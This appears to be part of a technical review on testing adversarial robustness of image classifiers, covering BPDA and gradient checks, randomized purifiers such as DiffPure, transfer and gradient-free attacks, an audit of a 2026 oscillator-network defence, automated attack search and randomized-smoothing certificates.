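Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that the best attack on BAT's second network succeeds on every image, so the two error rates are far apart and the condition is hard to meet. They also prove that a split such as 90% to 10% can never be the one best choice, so the finding that BAT worked best at about that split was another sign that the attack was flawed.

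### When BPDA's identity stand-in fails

BPDA with the identity broke the masked front end but did poorly against DiffPure. The difference is in what each defence does to a perturbation. If g is the purifier and f the classifier, the true gradient is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) = J_g(x)^\top\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

where $J_g$ contains the derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input. BPDA replaces $J_g$ with the identity matrix, so it assumes that raising an input value by some amount raises the same output value by that amount. For the attack to work, this needs to be roughly true for changes as large as the attacker's. The exact derivative at a single point matters less, and on a spiky surface it may even be worse than the identity.

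*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* measured how purifiers respond to such changes. It added random patterns of +16/255 and −16/255 to an image, averaged the purified result over ten runs, and compared it with the purified original. With strong purifiers, many output values moved in the same direction whether the noise raised or lowered the corresponding input. For those values, the identity gives the attacker the wrong direction about half the time. These perturbations were four times the 4/255 limit in the paper's main attacks, so smaller ones may behave somewhat differently.

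The paper also compared two attacks that generated their images on the DDIM purifier, with five draws per step. One used the identity on the backward pass, and the other computed the gradient through DDIM.

| Defence under test | Success with the identity | Success with the gradient through DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| SSNI | 64.0% | 91.2% |
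| MimicDiffusion | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 15.8% | 58.0% |

The real gradient worked better against every defence, by 17 points for the mean filter and 48 for DiffPure. Since both attacks took five draws, noise in the gradient can't explain the difference. The last four defences all use diffusion models, yet the identity did about as well on SSNI as on the simpler defences, so an evaluator can't predict from the type of defence alone whether the identity will fail. The table doesn't show how well BPDA would do if the attacker ran each target defence on the forward pass.

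### Defences that optimize at test time

Many purifiers run an optimization loop before classification, and an attack that replaces the whole loop with a single substitute can approximate it poorly. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) re-evaluated nine defences that change the image or the model for each input. All nine were less robust than originally reported, and four weakened the underlying classifier.

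A purification defence by Shi and colleagues adjusts the image in small steps to make the classifier's outputs more consistent. Croce and colleagues attacked it by computing the classifier's gradient at the intermediate images and averaging the results, instead of treating the purification loop as the identity. This pushes every stage of the purification towards an error. With 1,000 steps of APGD, the attack reduced accuracy from the reported 51.02% to 3.7%. It averages over stages of the defence, not over random draws, which changes the gradient's direction instead of only making it less noisy.

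Every part of ADP, the noise-adding purifier that Lee and Kim later tested, is differentiable, so an attack can use its real gradient. The original evaluation instead used BPDA, which substitutes an approximation, and reported 69.71% accuracy. Croce and colleagues computed the real gradient and reduced accuracy to 33.7% with only ten APGD steps and 200 draws at each step. Lee and Kim's averaged PGD later gave almost the same figure, while the complete AutoAttack left about 60% in their test. The two studies may have used different versions of ADP, but their agreement again suggests that APGD can work on a random purifier if it has a good gradient and enough draws.

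An evaluator can also fix the random seed to measure how much of the attack's difficulty comes from randomness. Croce and colleagues did this with a purifier by Mao and colleagues. Accuracy under attack was 58.4% with randomness and gradients averaged over 16 draws per step, and 56.4% with a fixed seed and no averaging. The classifier alone had 59.4%, so neither the purifier's optimization nor its randomness was protecting the classifier.

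### What transfer attacks can show

A transfer attack makes its images on one model and tests them on another, so it doesn't need a gradient from the defence. Researchers got past CrossMax and the masked front end this way. Images that fool the defence on fresh draws are as valid as any other adversarial examples, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose a poor model to make them on. In the July 2026 tests, images made on a mean filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those made on DDIM.

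The attack also has to pass on its best image even when it failed on the first model. AutoAttack returns the unaltered image in that case, which is harmless when testing that model but makes a transfer test too easy. Croce and colleagues demonstrated this with SODEF, a defence that adds a layer based on differential equations to a robust classifier:

| Test on CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
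|---|---|
| Classifier alone, AutoAttack | 53.9% |
| SODEF, images transferred from AutoAttack | 60.9% |
| SODEF, images transferred from APGD | 52.2% |

Under AutoAttack, SODEF looked seven points better than the original classifier. That apparent improvement disappeared when Croce and colleagues ran APGD on every image and kept the altered versions with the highest loss, including those that hadn't fooled the classifier (last row).

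### What gradient-free attacks can show

Gradient-free attacks are good at exposing masked gradients in a deterministic model. If Square succeeds where PGD fails, masked gradients are probably the reason. But a gradient-free attack may still need accurate scores. A defence by Alfarra and colleagues, included in Croce and colleagues' study, raises the classifier's confidence in whatever class it already predicts. The scores then hardly change as the image changes, which hinders both Square and PGD. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence. The defence's reported accuracy had been 79.2%.

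Randomness interferes with all these methods. Square tries a change and keeps it if the score improves, but a random model's score can improve just because the model drew different numbers. On the networks without front ends, Square left 76% accuracy under random choice where plain PGD left 2%, so Square failed even though the gradients were fine. An evaluator who sees Square do worse than PGD therefore can't conclude that PGD is strong. Square's weak result against feature-level stochastic smoothing is also less reassuring than it seemed.

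Averaging helps Square, but it is expensive. Suppose a useful change shifts the loss by d, and a single reading of the loss has standard deviation s. To identify the better of two images 90% of the time, the attacker needs about

$$m = 3.3\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

draws for each image. If s is ten times d, that is about 330 draws per query, or more than 1.6 million runs of the model for Square's usual 5,000 queries. Gradient attacks need fewer runs because each gradient gives information about every colour value at once.

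A white-box evaluator can save computation by scoring the images before and after a change on the same random seeds. Most of the noise then cancels in the comparison, so the evaluator can use Square to check for masked gradients much as on a deterministic model. The attack may overfit to those seeds, as Xie and colleagues' attack on random rescaling overfit to its fixed set of sizes and positions. The evaluator should therefore change the seeds regularly during the search and score the final images on new ones.

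## How to decide that an attack was strong enough

No experiment can prove that an attack is the best possible, so an evaluator can only rule out the known reasons why an attack might fail on a weak defence. The order of the checks matters because a wrong gradient makes every later result unreliable, and the final score needs random draws that no earlier step has used.

| Step | Failure it catches |
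|---|---|
| 1. Fix the score | A figure that doesn't match how the system answers |
| 2. Verify the full gradient | Coding errors, blocked gradients and poor BPDA substitutes |
| 3. Tune plain PGD | A badly chosen step size |
| 4. Raise steps and draws separately until both accuracy curves flatten | Too little computation |
| 5. Change the loss and the target class | Vanishing gradients or the wrong objective |
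| 6. Run AutoAttack, with the repaired selection rule | Blind spots in the hand-tuned attack |
| 7. Add transfer and gradient-free attacks | Masked gradients |
| 8. Attack a version with the random numbers fixed | Difficulty that comes only from noise |
| 9. Raise ε until accuracy reaches zero | An attack that fails even when success should be easy |
| 10. Score the chosen images on fresh draws | Lucky errors and lucky escapes |

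If any of steps 5 to 9 gives a lower accuracy, the evaluator takes the better attack back to step 4 and tunes it again.

### Checking the gradient

An evaluator can compare the gradient with the measured change in the loss. For a direction v of length 1 and a small distance η, the two sides of this formula should agree:

$$v^\top\nabla_x L(x) \approx \frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

Both losses on the right must use the same random draws, or noise will swamp the difference.

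*DRIFT* ran this check on its defence, which passes each image through one of four small trained filters, chosen at random. It tried ten random directions per image. The median gradient length was 1.67, and the median mismatch between the two sides was 0.005 to 0.008, depending on η. The paper concludes that the gradients are informative.

The mismatch is small in absolute terms but at least as large as the typical slope along a random direction. A 224 × 224 colour image, the usual input for this network, has 150,528 values, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the slope along it is typically only about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. A gradient of all zeros could therefore have passed the check. The check also used BPDA with the identity in place of the filters, so it did not test the exact gradient.

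It is better to choose v along the gradient, where the slope should equal the gradient's length, and to report the ratio of the measured slope to that length. A ratio near 1 shows that the code is right. The evaluator should then take one attack step of size α and compare the rise in the loss with the predicted rise, α times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the loss rises much less than predicted, the gradient may be correct at that point but useless over the distance the attack moves.

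Plots of the loss have a similar problem of scale. *DRIFT* shows a smooth loss surface around an image, but the plot extends to an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.017 from the image. An attack that changes every value by 4/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 6.1, so the surface could be smooth near the image and rough over most of the attack's path.

### What a flat curve means

If accuracy is still falling as the attack gets more computation, the last accuracy measured is too high. The main results in *DRIFT* use five draws per step and a perturbation limit of 4/255. At that limit, increasing the number of draws to 20 lowered accuracy on one network from 57.62% to 38.57%.

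Five draws were too few, probably because they often missed at least one of the four filters. If the defence is equally likely to pick each filter, five draws miss at least one 77% of the time, and 20 draws miss at least one about 1% of the time. Instead of sampling, an attacker could compute the gradient through each filter once per step, which takes four gradients, fewer than the main test used.

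Chance can hide a small fall or create one. Suppose that doubling the steps turns b images from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, out of N. The standard error of the change in accuracy is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}$$

With 512 images, b = 15 and c = 9, accuracy falls by 1.2 points with a standard error of 1.0. This is too uncertain to tell whether the curve is flat or falling, so the evaluator needs more images, or more scoring draws if the model's randomness causes most of the changes.

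A flat curve shows only that one attack, with one loss and one way of computing the gradient, has stopped improving. The baseline attack on random transformations levelled off while the model's accuracy was still far higher than it was under a better attack. A flat loss curve is even weaker evidence. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded every step of 20-step PGD on small, deterministic classifiers of clothing images, using 3,000 images per model. The loss levelled off before the last step, and its curves looked similar for adversarially trained models whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

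### Raising the limit until the model fails

With a limit of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. With a limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. An attack that leaves accuracy high at these limits is failing for reasons other than the classifier's robustness.

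The test is useful well before those extremes. When *DRIFT* ran PGD on the classifier without its filters and tested the resulting images on the full defence, accuracy fell only from 74.66% at 4/255 to 58.62% at 20/255. PGD on the defence itself, with 20 draws, reduced accuracy to 18.47% at 8/255. Accuracy declined slowly under the first attack because it ignored the filters, and the paper rightly calls those figures upper bounds. The step size has to grow with the perturbation limit, or the attack may not have enough steps to reach the new limit.

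Reaching zero is a minimum requirement. An attack can succeed easily at 64/255 and still miss most of the adversarial examples within 8/255.

### How recent papers test their defences

Recent evaluations differ by a factor of 20 in the number of gradients per run. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a purifier that adds far more noise than DiffPure and pulls the image back towards the input during cleaning. *TARO* cleans an image by optimizing it with a diffusion model at several noise levels. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* proposes a network with random internal starting states.

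| Source | PGD steps | Draws per step | Gradient | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DRIFT* | 40 | 5 | Through the filters, with BPDA as a second test | Rule not stated |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 200 on CIFAR-10, 20 on ImageNet | 20 | Through the whole purifier | 512 fixed images, seven seeds |
| *TARO* | 20 | 20 | One-step approximation | Answers use 20 draws |
| *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* | Up to 100, five restarts | 5 | Not described | Rule not stated |

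Nguyen and colleagues' PGD attack is the most thorough of the four, computing 4,000 gradients per CIFAR-10 image. Under the usual ℓ∞ limit, it reduced their purifier's accuracy to 59.52%, compared with 71.09% under AutoAttack and 85.24% under BPDA. But they measured their claimed ImageNet record of 44.23% with AutoAttack, which had overestimated accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 12 points. Their lead of about two points over the previous best purifier is also no larger than the standard error for 512 images.

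Nguyen and colleagues found that adding more noise during cleaning raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. They suspect that the extra noise misleads attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, some of the gain may come from a weaker attack, and they report no matching increase in the attack's steps or draws. Repeating the test with more draws at each noise level would show how much of the gain remains.

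The results in *TARO* are harder to interpret. With the approximate gradient, its basic version kept 88.27% accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit. Under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole optimization, it kept 71.09% on 128 images, but the description of this second test doesn't give the perturbation limit. The 17-point difference may therefore come from the approximation or from a different limit. For three of the four defences in the second test, the results are within two points of the paper's PGD results under the ℓ2 limit, where the basic version kept 69.21%. If the second test also used ℓ2, it doesn't measure the error in the 88.27%, and the ℓ∞ result still needs a test with the full gradient.

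Sample sizes also need more attention. Many of the percentages that *DRIFT* gives for one network are exact multiples of 1/189, which suggests those tests used only 189 images. If so, a percentage near 50% would have a standard error of 3.6 points.

### Auditing a claim from September 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* introduces oscillatory predictive learning (OPL), a good case for an audit because the paper reports several checks, one of which gave a surprising result. OPL's network consists of rotating units, called oscillators, that start in random positions at each prediction and pull their neighbours towards agreement. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns the class labels. It never trains on attacked images.

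These are its results on CIFAR-10. PGD used five restarts and five draws per step.

| Test | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81% | 86.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% | 82.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% | 82.28% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% | 82.26% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% | 82.11% |
| AutoAttack, rand | 76.63% | not reported |
| Square | 81.81% | not reported |
| Images transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% | 78.52% |

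The checks support some of the paper's case. PGD lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by almost 11 points, so the gradients contain some useful information. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a version with four-dimensional oscillators, instead of OPL's two-dimensional ones, to 0.03%, which makes a simple coding error unlikely. Randomness doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to the attacks, because a separately trained version with the randomness switched off had 76.81% accuracy under attack.

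Other checks are less informative than the paper suggests. It cites the steady fall in accuracy with more steps as a sign of informative gradients, but accuracy can also fall steadily under a poor attack. It cites Square's weaker result as evidence against gradient masking, but Square often does badly on randomized models whether or not gradients are masked.

The transfer result is the most important. An ordinary ResNet-50 supplied the gradients for the transferred images, so the attacker used no information about OPL. They still fooled OPL more often than images made with OPL's own gradients, by 5.5 points under the ℓ∞ limit and 3.6 under ℓ2. The ℓ2 curve was almost perfectly flat, which again shows that an attack can converge and still miss adversarial examples.

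The paper acknowledges that a stronger adaptive attack might lower its figures. In its own results, single-draw accuracy under the best ℓ∞ attack is already at most about 70.6%. Counting an image as broken when either PGD or the transfer attack breaks it could lower this further, to 59.9% if the two attacks broke entirely different images.

The same kind of network without the predictive training had 64.98% accuracy under AutoAttack and 67.05% on transferred images, so the attack with access to its gradients was stronger, as expected. Adding the training raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.54 on transferred images. Comparing the lower of each network's two scores gives a gain of 5.6 points, so about half of the reported improvement may come from gradients that became harder for the attack to follow.

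Masked gradients could explain this, but so could poor attack settings, since the paper gives no PGD step size and doesn't vary the number of draws. The tests may also have used different trained networks, because the AutoAttack figure is an average over five networks, and the paper gives the length of the first training stage as 400 epochs in some places and 700 in another. The restarts are an unlikely cause, because they give a random model more chances to err, which would make PGD look stronger.

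These runs would settle most of the question:

- **Compare the losses.** For photographs where only the transferred image succeeded, the evaluator measures OPL's average loss on both altered versions. A higher loss on the transferred image means PGD failed at its own objective. A lower loss means the objective is at fault.
- **Continue from the transferred images.** PGD starts from them instead of from random points, and keeps the best image it finds.
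- **Remove the randomness.** With the oscillators' starting positions fixed, the evaluator can run the standard version of AutoAttack, including its targeted attacks and Square.
- **Transfer from closer relatives.** The four-dimensional version is one candidate. Another appears in the paper's list of trial runs, where two networks with identical listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%. If the second figure is right, that network has OPL's architecture and gradients that an attack can follow.
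- **Extend the sweeps.** The evaluator tries 5, 20 and 100 draws with 100, 400 and 1,000 steps, then raises ε until accuracy reaches zero.

If OPL's accuracy stayed near 70% through all of these, that would be an impressive result for a network that never saw an attacked image. A large drop would show that misleading gradients had weakened the earlier attacks. The present evidence doesn't show which would happen. It also doesn't support the claimed lead of 5.34 points over DiffPure, because the paper compares OPL with DiffPure's original score, not the much lower ones from later attacks.

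### Letting a program search for the attack

Few evaluators have time to try every combination of loss, gradient and settings by hand. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) observed that experts assemble most adaptive attacks from the same parts, including the attack algorithm and its settings, the loss, averaging over random draws, and changes to the network such as removing a layer or using BPDA. They built a program that tries combinations of these parts and keeps those that work.

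"Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses" reports tests of an automatic attack-search program on 24 defences. On ten of them, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others its attacks were about as strong or stronger. This partly answers Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The program can find a good combination of known parts, but it may fail against a defence that can only be broken with a new idea.

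Automated search also makes lucky errors more of a problem, because a program may try hundreds of attacks on a randomized defence. The program should use one set of images to choose the attack and a different set to measure its strength, with new random draws.

Language models may remove the restriction to a fixed list of parts, because they can read a defence's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability. Their agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of defences with real research code. These results are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what an agent could do now, because models have since become much better at programming.

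### What a certificate adds

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Randomized smoothing can also give a lower bound, using a proof that covers every attack up to a given perturbation size.

Suppose the defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, and the classifier gives the true class on a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half. Moving the image by an ℓ2 distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Most of the old and new clouds overlap when d is small compared with σ, so the share of correct answers can't fall very far. In the worst case it stays above one half, and the true class keeps winning the vote, for every d smaller than

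$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. Certified accuracy at a given distance is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and whose R is at least that large. For the same voting classifier, images and limit,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

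The evaluator has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The number of samples also limits how large R can be. If all of 100 noisy copies get the right class, the evaluator can claim only that p is at least 0.933, which gives R = 0.75 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies do, R rises to 1.9 for the same classifier.

Suppose a smoothed model has 45% certified accuracy and 60% accuracy under attack. The 15% of images between these figures are undecided. A better attack might break them all, or more samples and a tighter proof might certify them all, so the gap doesn't show which bound is loose. An attack should almost never fool the full vote on a certified image, so if one does, the evaluator should look for a bug.

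Comparing one defence's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under attack doesn't show which is more robust. *DRIFT* compares its own 55.34% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 distance of 1 with a smoothed network's certified accuracy of 45.00%. The smoothed network's true robust accuracy could be above 55.34%, and DRIFT's could be below 45%. The paper warns that the two kinds of figure are not equivalent, but it still describes its defence as exceeding the smoothed one.

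The attack's perturbation limit also has to match the certificate's. On CIFAR-10, changing every colour value by 8/255 moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. A certificate for an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255.

Without a certificate, the only proven lower bound is zero, and other theorems about a defence may not raise it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their cleaned image is likely to stay near the input, but the classifier can still misclassify a nearby image. The theorem in *DRIFT* covers attacks made on a single filter, but not an attacker who uses all four.

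### What an evaluation should report

A reader can check an attack if the evaluation includes at least the following:

- **Score:** whether the model answers once, votes over n draws or faces r tries, with clean accuracy under the same rule.
- **Test set:** the number of images, how the evaluator chose them, the perturbation limit and the standard error.
- **Attack settings:** steps, step size, draws, restarts, starting points, loss and target classes.
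- **Gradient:** which parts are exact and which are approximate, with the ratios from the gradient check.
- **Convergence:** one set of results with only the steps changing and another with only the draws changing.
- **Separate attacks:** accuracy under each attack, including transfer and gradient-free ones, and the share of images that at least one attack breaks.
- **AutoAttack:** the version, and whether it includes the repair for random models.
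- **Controls:** results with the randomness fixed, and at rising values of ε until accuracy reaches zero.
- **Final scoring:** how the evaluator chose each altered image, and how many fresh draws produced its score.
- **Certificate, if there is one:** the noise level, number of samples, confidence and distance.
- **Files:** the code, the trained weights and the altered images, so that anyone can rerun the model on those images and confirm the errors.
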